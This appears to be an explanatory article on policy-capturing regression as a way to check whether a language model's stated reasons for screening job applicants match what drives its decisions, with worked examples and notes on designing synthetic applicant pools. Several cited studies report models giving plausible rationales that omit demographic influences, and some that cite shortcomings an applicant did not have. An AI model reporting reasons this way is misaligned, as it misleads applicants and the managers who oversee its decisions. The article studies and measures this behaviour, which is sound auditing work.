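# Policy-capturing regression of a language model's applicant-screening decisions

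## Policy capturing and the problem of a model's stated reasons

Policy capturing is a method from the psychology of judgment for working out how much each piece of information counts in someone's decisions. A researcher gives a person, called the judge, many cases whose features vary by design, records a decision on each, and fits a regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce those decisions. The judge can also be a large language model that accepts or rejects job applicants. The model will give a reason for each decision if the employer asks for one, and the researcher can use the weights to check those reasons without relying on the model's own account.

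Suppose a model screening applications for an accounting post rejects an applicant and writes, "The applicant has only two years of relevant experience." The applicant may stay in their current job for another two years and then reapply, or may dispute the reason if the file showed five years. A manager who spot-checks the screening reads the reasons to see whether the model applies the company's criteria, and whoever answers a complaint will probably quote them. European Union law may also entitle applicants to an explanation, so *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, treats the accuracy of the reported assessments as a compliance matter in itself.

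Nearly all of these uses assume that enough additional experience could have changed the decision. If the model would have rejected the same file with ten years of experience in it, waiting two years won't help the applicant, and the manager's check is uninformative.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

That assumption can fail without leaving any trace in the text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the same résumé under two names. The model granted an interview to Tamika Williams but not to Todd Baker. In both justifications it credited the applicant with some twenty years of IT work and a degree in electrical engineering, and raised concerns about the résumé's format and a career spent in government and military settings. It concluded that Williams's core skills would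 transfer, but counted the same background against Baker. A recruiter who saw only one of the justifications would have had no reason to question it.

The pair came from a scenario in which the model interviewed Black and female applicants at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher than White and male applicants with identical résumés. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the demographic signal, and found no mention of race or gender in the model's reasoning for any of them. Searches of three other models' justifications, under conditions where their decisions also differed by group, found no mention either. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often. Anyone reading the reasons would still face the same difficulty, because the evidence of the influence came from comparing the files and could not have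 come from either file alone.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that whether a model's stated reasons match how it reached its decision depends partly on the task. On a hard problem, the model may need its written steps to reach the answer, so those steps are more likely to reflect how it got there. Screening a résumé is easier, and most résumés contain enough strengths and shortcomings to support a plausible justification for either decision.

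Asking a model for a reason also affects the reasons it gives. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among films, people and other entities in a question-answering test, each with a short profile. The models explained a rejection by naming something missing from the rejected candidate's profile in 20.8% of items when unprompted and 72.5% when asked for such a reason, with little change in accuracy. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. Some of the reasons did bear on the choice, however. When Rastogi inserted the missing fact and asked again, one group of three models switched to the edited candidate more often than after an irrelevant sentence of similar length (an odds ratio of 3.57). A second group showed no reliable difference.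 None of these candidates was a job applicant, so the percentages do not carry over to hiring, but the procedure treats a stated reason as an applicant would, as a claim about what would change the decision.

An *attribute* is a feature of an applicant that the experimenter varies, such as years of experience (psychologists call it a cue), and its *levels* are the values it can take, such as two, five or ten years. A *rationale* is the reason a model writes for its decision. A *cited criterion* is an attribute that the model names in its rationale as a ground for the decision. A *fitted weight* is an attribute's coefficient in a regression of the decisions. It is roughly how far the decision shifts on average when that attribute changes and the others stay the same. In a *faithful rationale*, the model reports the factors that drove its decision.

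Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, describe two ways an explanation can fail to meet that last standard. It is *unsound* if it cites a factor that did not influence the answer, and *incomplete* if it omits one that did. They illustrate incompleteness with an example from earlier work by Matton and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The model preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of its answers. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it preferred the 54-year-old woman in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age in well over half the cases but never mentioned gender.

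The accounting rationale would be unsound if experience had no effect on the model's decision. It would also be incomplete if an employment gap, which it doesn't mention, had counted against the applicant. It could have both faults and still be true of the applicant, who does have two years of experience. *Can AI Judge You?* uses "fidelity" to mean only that the model's assessments and reasons agree with the résumé and the permissions in force, so a rationale can pass that check and still be unfaithful. The paper disclaims any finding about the model's internal computation.

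### From the lens model to personnel decisions

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people, and the method they used to get around it began in the study of perception. Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, observed that people don't perceive an object's size or distance directly. They rely on cues, such as the retinal image or the clarity of the outline, and each cue can mislead. He drew this as a lens, with the criterion (the true state of affairs that the person wants to know) on the left, the cues in the middle and the judgment on the right. Lines from the criterion to the cues represent how good an indicator each cue is, and lines from the cues to the judgment represent how heavily the person relies on each. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Heider had little interest in experiments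 or measurement, and Brunswik added both.

Kenneth Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik, applied the lens model to clinical judgment in a 1955 paper. His student Todd had asked 10 clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' tested IQs. Earlier work had mostly reported only accuracy figures like this one. To learn how the clinicians arrived at their estimates, Hammond fitted one regression that predicted the patients' tested IQs from four Rorschach cues, and a separate regression for each clinician that predicted that clinician's estimates from the same cues.

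Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that the best linear combination of the four cues correlated with real IQ at only 0.479, so the typical clinician was already nearly as accurate as those cues allowed. Comparing the equations also showed that some clinicians relied on cues unrelated to IQ, while others neglected cues that were related to it. When fitted on 39 patients, the equations predicted the same clinicians' estimates for the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85.

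Hammond and his co-workers later wrote the lens out as a formula, which in its usual simplified form is

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth. R_e measures how well a linear equation on the cues predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well such an equation predicts the judgments. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C is the correlation between what each leaves unexplained. C is usually small, and when it is zero, accuracy is the product of R_e, G and R_s. A judge with R_e = 0.8, G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.9 would then have an accuracy of about 0.65, even though each factor alone looks respectable.

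Hiring data seldom include the left side of the lens, the actual outcome. Nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and a synthetic applicant has no job performance to observe. Hammond's 1955 paper included a similar case. Clinicians predicted patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia, and because there was no outcome to check against, he compared two judges' equations with each other. This one-sided design came to be called policy capturing. It keeps only R_s and the weights behind it from the formula above, so it can describe what a judge relies on but not how good the judge's decisions are.

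Use of the method spread quickly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, listed business managers, graduate admissions committees, auditors, loan officers, military officers and trout hatchery employees among the people whose judgments researchers had fitted. Linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variation in their decisions. Industrial psychologists, who study behaviour at work, used the method particularly to study performance appraisal. By 1983 there was enough research for Hobson and Gibson to review in *Policy Capturing as an Approach to Understanding and Improving Performance Appraisal*, and in 1984 the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center in San Diego published a report on policy capturing and an index of officer quality. Schechtman (1987), in *The Effects of Appraisal Purpose and Prior Knowledge*, complained that most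 research on judgment in appraisal had used the technique. Researchers also applied it to pay and hiring. They fitted the pay rises that supervisors at a private hospital recommended, and the ratings that 66 managers gave to job applicants after reading their files and watching them on video. Age and sex affected the managers' ratings.

### The method in three steps

Applied to a model that screens applicants and explains itself, the procedure runs as follows.

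1. Vary the attributes. The experimenter writes synthetic applicants in which experience, education and the rest change independently of one another. Real applications will not do, because people with long experience also tend to be older and to have held more senior posts, and a regression then has trouble telling which of these the model responded to.
2. Fit the decisions. The model decides on every applicant, and a regression of those decisions on the attributes yields a fitted weight for each one.
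3. Compare the fit with the reasons. If the rationales keep citing an attribute whose weight is close to zero, they may be unsound. If an attribute carries a large weight and the rationales hardly ever mention it, they are probably incomplete.

Studies of people have long included a version of the third step. In a 2001 study that Dhami and Mumpower use as their example, Dhami and Ayton sent 81 British judges 41 hypothetical bail cases that varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats, used to measure consistency, and seven others were used to test the fitted models. After deciding the cases, the judges ranked the cues by how much importance they had attached to them, so that their stated policies could be compared with their captured ones. Psychologists call the agreement between the two self-insight.

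The regression has to be fitted separately for each judge. Suppose one recruiter adds a point for every previous employer because it suggests breadth, and another subtracts a point because it suggests restlessness. A pooled regression would give the number of employers a weight of zero, which describes neither recruiter. Real judges also differ. The hospital supervisors varied appreciably in which factors affected their recommendations, and a long-standing criticism of job interviewers is that they base decisions on different factors and hold different standards. Pooling would also invalidate the third step, because each judge's stated reasons would be compared with a weight based partly on other judges' decisions.

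### When the judge is a language model

It is less obvious what counts as one judge with a language model than with a person. The sensible unit is one version of a model with one prompt and one set of sampling settings, because changing any of these can change the regression weights. Karvonen and Marks found that three commercial models, told to answer only yes or no and given a description of Meta's company culture, selected Black and White applicants for interviews at rates 6 to 9 percentage points apart. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Asking for a rationale can therefore change the decisions it is supposed to explain, so an experimenter who wants to test rationales should fit the regression to decisions made under the same prompt that produced the rationales.

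In most other respects the model is the easier subject. Forty-one bail cases is a fair amount to ask of a working judge, and it covers a tiny part of the combinations that nine cues allow. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, generated every combination of their chosen attributes, 10,800 freelancer profiles in all, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, scored all 172,800 pairs, and did so three times over. It did not tire, and a model that meets each applicant in a fresh call carries no memory of the last one, so a weak file gains nothing from following a worse one. (An experimenter who puts twenty applicants into a single conversation gives that advantage away.)

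It is also easy to run a model repeatedly on the same input, which matters because sampling can make its output vary. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, only 2.48% of the pairs received different scores across the three runs, and never by more than one point on a ten-point scale. When human judges see the same cases twice, their two sets of answers typically correlate only moderately. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but a more consistent judge allows each weight to be estimated more precisely.

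Hoffmann and colleagues carried out the first two steps on a hiring task. Their prompt also asked for a brief explanation, because explaining tends to improve performance on complex evaluations, but their regression used only the scores. No published study seems to have taken all three steps on a language model's hiring decisions. The evidence on the third step comes from other tasks and from people.

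The model differs most from the bail judges in the third step. Each judge ranked the cues once for the whole exercise, so an analyst could compare that ranking directly with one set of weights. The model writes a new rationale for every applicant. It may cite experience for one and a missing certificate for the next, while the regression produces a single weight for each attribute across the pool.

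## How a constant weighing of several factors can look inconsistent

Someone with the rationales but no regression can still check them against each other. If the model rejected one applicant for "too little experience", it should not have accepted anyone else with the same experience or less. This test requires only the files and the decisions, and rejected applicants apply it without training. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, imagine a refused borrower who finds that another customer met the same stated condition and complains that "he wasn't denied a loan, like I was!"

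The test works if the language model applies a *cutoff rule*, which rejects any applicant who lacks one requirement, whatever their other strengths. It can fail under a *compensatory model*, in which strength on one attribute makes up for weakness on another. The standard compensatory model is additive, meaning that each attribute earns points and the total determines the decision.

### Sixteen applicants and one rule

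In this invented example, four yes/no attributes describe each applicant. Relevant experience earns 3 points, software skill 2, a professional certificate 2 and an unbroken work history 0. The model accepts anyone with at least 4 points. There are 16 possible profiles, but each row of the table covers two of them because work history doesn't affect the score.

| Experience | Software skill | Certificate | Points | Decision |
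|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 | accept |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | accept |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | accept |
| yes | no | no | 3 | reject |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | accept |
| no | yes | no | 2 | reject |
| no | no | yes | 2 | reject |
| no | no | no | 0 | reject |

The model scores Ana and Ben by the same rule. Ana has only software skill, so she gets 2 points and the model rejects her, citing her lack of experience. Ben also has software skill and no experience, but his certificate makes up for that by raising his score to 4, and the model accepts him. Anyone who compares the two files will see the same shortcoming and opposite decisions. The reason given to Ana is still true, because experience would have raised her score to 5.

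The model accepts 8 of the 16 profiles, including 2 with no experience. Because of those 2, the test flags every rejection for lack of experience. This covers 6 profiles, including 4 (those with either software skill or a certificate) that the model would have accepted if they had experience.

It is no better at picking out false reasons. Suppose Ana's work history has a break in it, and the model had given the break as its reason for rejecting her. That would be untrue, since an unbroken history would have left her on 2 points. The test flags this reason as well, but only because the model accepted four other profiles with a break, so the true reason and the false one get the same result. Any two of experience, software skill and the certificate are enough to pass, and no single attribute is indispensable. The test therefore flags every one-attribute reason the model could give. (The extra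 point for experience never changes a decision here, which will matter when a regression has to recover the points.)

This doesn't depend on a convenient choice of points. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) contains a synthetic classifier that grants students interviews according to which of four subjects they took. It accepts 7 of the 16 combinations, and each subject is missing from at least one accepted combination.

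### What a true reason implies about other applicants

An attribute is *decisive* for an applicant if changing it, with everything else fixed, reverses the decision. Experience and the certificate are both decisive for Ana. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, distinguish this from a *sufficient reason*, which is a minimal set of the applicant's attributes that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the file contains. They prove that two applicants who share a sufficient reason must receive the same decision. Sharing a decisive attribute doesn't guarantee this, because an attribute is decisive only in the sense that changing it would reverse the decision for that particular applicant.

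The only sufficient reason for rejecting Ana is that she lacks both experience and a certificate. The model rejects all four profiles that lack both. The cross-applicant test would have worked if it had used both factors together, but it fails when it uses either one alone.

For the applicant who has none of the four attributes, by contrast, no single attribute is decisive, because even experience would bring the total to only 3 points. There are three sufficient reasons for the decision, since lacking any two of the three attributes that earn points is enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Necessary reasons are short but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous.

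Sufficient reasons also tend to include more than one factor. Chen and colleagues searched about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, described by 23 features, for rules that no past applicant contradicted. One such rule covered 700 people who had a poor external risk score and had used at least 73% of their revolving credit. The researchers' model predicted that all 700 would default. In an earlier study of the same data, which they cite, the shortest rules of this kind averaged 2.9 features. A rationale that names a single shortcoming will therefore often not hold for every applicant.

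*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that American credit law requires creditors to give refused applicants only the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed.

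The two methods identify different shortfalls for Ana. The average across all 16 profiles is 1.5 points for experience and 1 for the certificate, so experience is her largest shortfall by that comparison. The applicants who pass with exactly 4 points also have no experience, and compared with them she falls short only on the certificate. Two people with identical files could therefore receive different but true reasons from an unchanged rule. Barocas and colleagues add that choosing what to disclose gives the decision maker considerable power over the applicant.

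A graded version of the test copes better. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability that they call sufficiency:

sufficiency = Pr(decision on x′ = decision on x, given that the reason for x also holds of x′)

Here x is the applicant who received the reason, and x′ is an applicant drawn at random from all applicants the reason fits. "Lacks experience" fits 8 profiles, and the model rejects 6 of them, so its sufficiency is 0.75. "Lacks experience and a certificate" has a sufficiency of 1. "Has a break in work history" has a sufficiency of 0.5, the same as the overall rejection rate.

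The measure gives the true reason a higher score than the false one, but a true reason can still score well below 1. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and explained each verdict by the word with the largest coefficient. These explanations scored about 0.71 even though they came from the model's actual weights, partly because the estimator gives a zero to any reason that fits no other case. Explaining every verdict by the review's first word scored 0.48.

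The scores also depend on who is in the pool. If applicants with a break in work history also tended to lack experience, "has a break in work history" would score above the overall rejection rate even if it had affected no decisions. This test therefore needs independently varied attributes as much as the regression does.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes that an explanation of one answer should also let a person predict the model's answers on other inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though the original answer was right.

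By that standard Ana's rationale is poor, because a reader who took it for a rule would wrongly predict that Ben would be rejected. This is a reasonable criticism of the rationale's usefulness, and mentioning the certificate would fix the problem. But the criticism is no reason to think that experience played no part in Ana's rejection.

### When holistic judgment becomes an excuse

An employer can also use this argument to defend a reason that does not deserve it. Whenever someone finds an accepted applicant with the cited shortcoming, the employer can reply that the model weighs the whole file and that something else must have compensated for the shortcoming.

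Courts also hear people defend seemingly inconsistent decisions by saying that they weighed several factors. American prosecutors may dismiss some prospective jurors without proving them unfit, but not because of their race. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the prosecutor had dismissed Carolyn Wright, a Black woman, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. Wright had some connection to 34 people involved in the case, but the prosecutor had accepted three white prospective jurors who knew 31, 27 and 18 of them. The Court held that it is evidence of discrimination if a stated reason applies just as well to an "otherwise-similar" person whom the prosecutor accepted, even if the two people are not identical.

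Justice Thomas answered in dissent that the prosecutor had given several reasons. The furniture store where the murders took place had sued Wright over a debt, and she had worked at the same shop as the defendant's father. She also knew more defence witnesses than any of the three people she was compared with, and those three had ties to the victims' families that made them attractive to the prosecution. Thomas thought none of them was similar enough to Wright for the comparison to mean anything.

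Comparing a single pair of files can't settle that kind of dispute, because almost any two people differ in something that might have counted. The majority conceded that Wright's dismissal might have been permissible in another context. It also relied on the wider pattern, including the fact that over six trials the prosecution had dismissed 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have dismissed.

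The excuse is hardest to refute when the rationale cites every factor. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that a rule listing every feature of a rejected case is trivially consistent, since it fits only cases with the same features. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on the film reviews by highlighting every word. Such an explanation has a sufficiency of 1 by definition, but their estimate was 0 because no explanation occurred twice. They also prove that when explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish a method with perfect sufficiency from one that scores 0.5. A rationale such as "the application as a whole was not competitive" could instead fit any applicant, but it is just as hard to check.

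*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a way to detect such rationales. A predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it, and the explanation counts as useful only if the guesses improve. For the 16 profiles, "lacks experience" should help somewhat, while "not competitive as a whole" gives the predictor no useful information.

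An appeal to holistic judgment is useful only if someone estimates the weights from the decisions and the results could show the appeal to be wrong. For example, it would count against the appeal if a cited criterion carried no weight. An applicant's other strengths can explain why a shortcoming that matters did not lead to rejection, but they can't explain a rationale that cites the break in Ana's work history, because the 16 profiles form eight pairs that differ only in work history, and both members of every pair get the same decision.

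The excuse also fails if no stable rule predicts the decisions. The kind of rule has to be restricted, because if a list of 16 verdicts counted as a rule, any of the 65,536 possible sets of decisions would follow one. A rule that adds up points and applies a pass mark can produce only 1,882 of those sets, or just under 3%, even when some attributes count against the applicant.

Suppose a model accepts the applicant who has only experience and software skill, and the one who has only a certificate and an unbroken history. It rejects the applicant with only experience and a certificate, and the one with only software skill and an unbroken history. Each pair of applicants has every attribute once between them, so the two pairs have the same combined total however many points each attribute is worth. The accepted pair would need at least twice the pass mark between them and the rejected pair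 would need less, so no allocation of points can produce these decisions. The model might still follow a stable rule in which the value of one attribute depends on another, which a later test for interactions can detect. A stable rule can no longer explain the decisions when the same file gets different decisions on repetition, or when rules fitted to some of the applicants predict the rest no better than chance.

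How often that happens with language models seems to vary. Gemini's scores for freelancers, described earlier, hardly changed between runs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that repeated ratings of résumés drifted, and that the "fast" and "slow" versions of some providers' models gave very different ratings. Gemini's average rating for a fraud-related job was 62.5 in the fast version and 33.3 in the slow one, while ChatGPT's two versions differed by only 0.2 points for a finance job. An employer who changed versions halfway through a hiring round could get contradictory decisions even if each version applied its own rule consistently.

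*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. The models sometimes failed to pick that candidate, in some cases because they declined to choose. Performance varied enough between models that the paper recommends validity audits of any commercial hiring tool. A model that counted every qualification in a candidate's favour and kept its weights constant should pick the better-qualified candidate, so an employer can't attribute these failures to holistic judgment.

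## Building a pool of synthetic applicants with crossed attributes

The 16 invented profiles form a small *crossed pool*, a set of applicants that includes every combination of attribute levels. Statisticians call this a full factorial design. To build a pool for a real model, the experimenter has to choose attributes and levels, cross them, remove applicants who could not exist, and turn each remaining combination into an application that the model can read. A mistake in any of these steps can inflate an attribute's estimated weight or hide its effect.

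### Choosing attributes and levels

Most attributes come from the job advertisement, because its criteria are likely to appear in a rationale. *Can AI Judge You?* collected descriptions of 14 jobs in India and used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to sort the qualifications in each into required and preferred. For a backend software engineer, for example, SQL (a language for querying databases) was required and Docker (a tool for packaging software) was preferred. Fifteen experts then compared résumés that differed in a single qualification. They agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgments, so the advertised criteria were a good but imperfect guide to what people in the field value.

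The applicants also have to differ in anything that might influence the model without appearing in the reasons it gives. A regression can't give a weight to an attribute that never changes, so an experimenter who varies only the advertised criteria won't discover that the applicants' names affected the decisions. In *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, Aguinis and Bradley (2014) warn that the risk of leaving out an important variable is high when the decision is complex.

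Names are an obvious attribute to vary. For each of 6,007 American entry-level job postings, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) pairs candidates who have the same education, employment history, age and gender but different names, drawn at random from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. Drawing from a list matters because a single name can have its own effect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of an engineer's résumé at 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and at 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Only the first surname is associated with India's protected castes and tribes, but across 80 names the audit found no significant difference between names with that association and names without it. An experimenter who used only those two names could have mistaken the gap for an effect of caste.

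Writing style may also matter. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compares résumés that differ only in the wording of the opening summary, to test whether models favour text they wrote themselves.

The number of levels for each attribute depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains that extreme values are the most useful for measuring how steeply judgments rise with an attribute, but can't show whether the relationship is curved. One and nine years of experience are enough to test whether experience affects the model's decisions, but the experimenter needs a value in between, such as five years, to test whether the effect levels off.

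When the model only accepts or rejects, the attribute levels must also produce some applicants it accepts and some it rejects. If every applicant in the invented example had software skill and a certificate, the model would accept them all, and the regression would give experience no weight even though it earns the most points.

*Can AI Judge You?* used résumés for an engineering job that varied too little to change one model's decisions. For each job, the study started with a résumé that had all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. This gave 15 versions for each job and 210 résumés in total. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, judged each résumé 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations. For the engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when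 three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. But when asked for a decision instead of a score, the same model shortlisted every version every time. Across all jobs, a score of 53 best separated the model's acceptances from its rejections, and even the weakest engineering résumés averaged more than that.

Across the audit, removing one required qualification lowered the applicant's average score in 79% to 100% of the jobs, depending on the model. It changed the shortlisting rate in 71% of the jobs for GPT-OSS-120B but in none for Nemotron-3-Ultra. Adding all three preferred qualifications changed the shortlisting rate in at most 29% of the jobs for any model, and it couldn't raise the rate where a model already shortlisted the original résumé every time.

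This loss also affected the regressions. The three required qualifications had significantly unequal effects on scores in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, and the preferred ones did in 27. For shortlisting decisions, those figures fell to 15 and 1. When scoring, GPT-OSS-120B deducted nearly 20 points from an engineer without SQL, 11 from one without experience of REST APIs (a common way to connect programs) and 4 from one without automated testing, although the job description required all three. Each preferred qualification added about 2 points. The audit cites the weaker results from decisions as evidence against yes/no screening. That is fair if the employer wants fine distinctions, but a pool with more borderline applicants would probably have revealed more of these differences in the decisions too.

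A pilot run of a few dozen applicants can show whether the model accepts nearly all of them. If it does, the experimenter can lower the attribute levels, for example by replacing three years of experience with one. An acceptance rate between 30% and 70% is a sensible target. A stricter prompt would also produce more rejections, but it would change the screening behavior being studied, so it is suitable only if the employer would use that prompt too.

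### Why crossing works

In the 16 profiles, the effect of experience is the difference in acceptance rate between the eight applicants who have it and the eight who don't. The model accepts six of those with experience and two of those without, a difference of 50 percentage points. Both groups contain equal numbers of applicants with software skill, certificates and unbroken work histories, so none of these can account for the difference. The same comparison gives 50 points for software skill, 50 for the certificate and 0 for work history.

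Attributes are less evenly mixed among real applicants. Suppose 160 people apply, 80 with an unbroken work history and 80 with a break. Sixty of the first group have relevant experience, compared with 20 of the second, while software skill and certificates are spread evenly across both. The model accepts 50 people with unbroken histories and 30 with breaks. An unbroken history therefore seems to raise the chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points, although the model gives it no weight.

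A regression that includes experience can correct for this, but the fitted weights become less precise. With two correlated attributes, the variance of each weight grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between them. In this example r is 0.5 and the factor is 1.33. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 5.3, so the experimenter would need more than five times as many applicants to get an equally precise weight. If everyone with experience had an unbroken history and nobody else did, no number of applicants would be enough. The regression also can't correct for anything that the experimenter failed to record, such as the tone of a cover letter. In a crossed pool r is zero for every pair of attributes.

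Researchers also use invented candidates to study human recruiters, because candidates' attributes are often hard to separate in data from real careers. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience chose between paired candidates whose attributes the researchers had varied.

Crossing also produces more applicants who reveal how a judge trades one attribute against another. In McClelland's example, the members of a university admissions committee easily agree on a student with high test scores and high grades, or on one who is weak in both. A student with excellent test scores and mediocre grades is more likely to expose differences in how they weigh the two. Such students are rare in a random sample because good scores and good grades tend to go together, but a crossed pool has as many of them as of any other kind.

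### Editing one qualification at a time

Many audits start from a single résumé and change one thing at a time. This needs far fewer files and shows directly whether an attribute is decisive for that applicant, but it can badly mislead about the weights. The invented applicant who has all four attributes scores 7 points. Removing any one attribute leaves at least 4 points, so the model still accepts. As in the earlier example, the model also still rejects the applicant who has none when any one attribute is added. Both sets of edits suggest that none of the attributes matter, although three of the four do.

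*Can AI Judge You?* goes further than this but doesn't fully cross the six qualifications. It includes every combination of the three removals and every combination of the three additions, but no résumé combines a removal with an addition. A full crossing would take 64 versions per job instead of 15. In each of the 49 missing versions, the applicant lacks at least one required qualification and has at least one preferred qualification.

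The audit contains no engineer who lacks SQL, which is required, but knows Docker, which is preferred, so it can't show whether Docker would make up for the missing SQL. The audit didn't need such applicants to check that each qualification moved the judgment in the right direction. Leaving them out would be a serious gap in a test of rationales, which has to allow for these trade-offs.

### The size of the pool, and what a fraction gives up

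The number of profiles is the number of levels of each attribute multiplied together. For the accounting post, an experimenter might use three levels of experience, four groups of names, and two levels each for a degree, a certificate, software skill and a career break, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 applicants. One more yes/no attribute would double that to 384. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 10,800 profiles this way for their freelancer experiment. For human judges, Aguinis and Bradley recommend at least five cases per attribute, which would be only 30 here, but that minimum reflects how much people can be asked to read, and the main limit with a language model is cost.

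If the full pool is too large to run, the experimenter can use a carefully chosen subset, called a fractional factorial design. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes half-fractions, quarter-fractions and smaller ones. The attributes can remain uncorrelated, but the experimenter can no longer tell some effects apart.

The three attributes that earn points in the invented example illustrate this. Taken alone, they have eight combinations. A half-fraction could keep the applicant who has all three attributes and the three applicants who have exactly one. The model accepts the applicant with all three, who has 7 points, and rejects the others, who have 3, 2 and 2.

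A second model that ignores certificates and accepts only people with both experience and software skill would make the same four decisions. Each model accepts one of the two applicants with a certificate and neither of the two without, so the certificate appears to have the same effect in both. Testing the full set of eight applicants distinguishes the models, because the points-based model accepts three of the four with a certificate and one of the four without, while the second model accepts one of four in each group.

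The fractional design confounded the certificate's effect with an *interaction*, so the two could not be separated. An interaction is a dependence of one attribute's effect on the level of another. In the second model, for example, software skill helps only if the applicant also has experience. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, describes confounding as a drawback of the smaller design.

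Larger fractions of the full pool are safer. With five yes/no attributes, an experimenter can choose 16 of the 32 profiles so that each attribute's own effect is confounded only with the interaction among the other four, which is seldom large. Each two-attribute interaction is then confounded with the interaction among the remaining three. But using a fraction saves little when a model can judge a few hundred applicants cheaply, and the full pool lets the experimenter test every interaction.

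### Applicants who could not exist

Crossing attributes can produce impossible applicants, such as one who has no work experience but has managed a team at work. An experimenter can learn little about how a model treats real applicants from its responses to these. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies. Of the 98 that used invented cases, 76 crossed the attributes, and only two of those 76 removed the unrealistic combinations.

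Deleting impossible combinations reintroduces some correlation between attributes. Suppose experience is either none or six years, and the applicant either has or hasn't managed a team. Deleting the impossible combination, management with no experience, leaves three of the four, and if these occur equally often, the correlation between experience and management is 0.5. Aguinis and Bradley suggest replacing unrealistic cases with realistic ones to keep some balance. Another solution is to merge the two attributes into one with three levels: no experience, six years without managing anyone, and six years including management. The merged attribute can be fully crossed with all the others. Hoffmann and colleagues merged freelancers' ratings, badges and completed projects in the same way, since someone who has completed no projects can't have a rating.

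Unusual but plausible applicants should stay in the pool. McClelland recommends limiting the combinations to plausible ones, and his example of an absurd case is a student with perfect test scores and a grade average of zero. Someone with nine years of experience and no certificate is uncommon but plausible, and is one of the most informative applicants for comparing the weights on experience and certification.

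### From a row of attributes to an application

The simplest way to turn each combination into a text is to use a template, with one sentence for each attribute level and everything else the same. For more realism, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) builds résumés on OpenResume, a set of about 3,000 synthetic candidates based on anonymised real careers, and adds occupational details from a U.S. Department of Labor database. If a language model writes the résumés, it should preferably not be the model under test, which might favour its own style.

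The text must convey the attribute clearly. *Can AI Judge You?* also asked its four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected added preferred qualifications, but detection of removed required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attribute can therefore get a low weight because the model didn't detect that it was missing, rather than because the model treats it as unimportant. The experimenter can check for this by asking about the attributes in separate calls, so that the questions don't affect the decisions.

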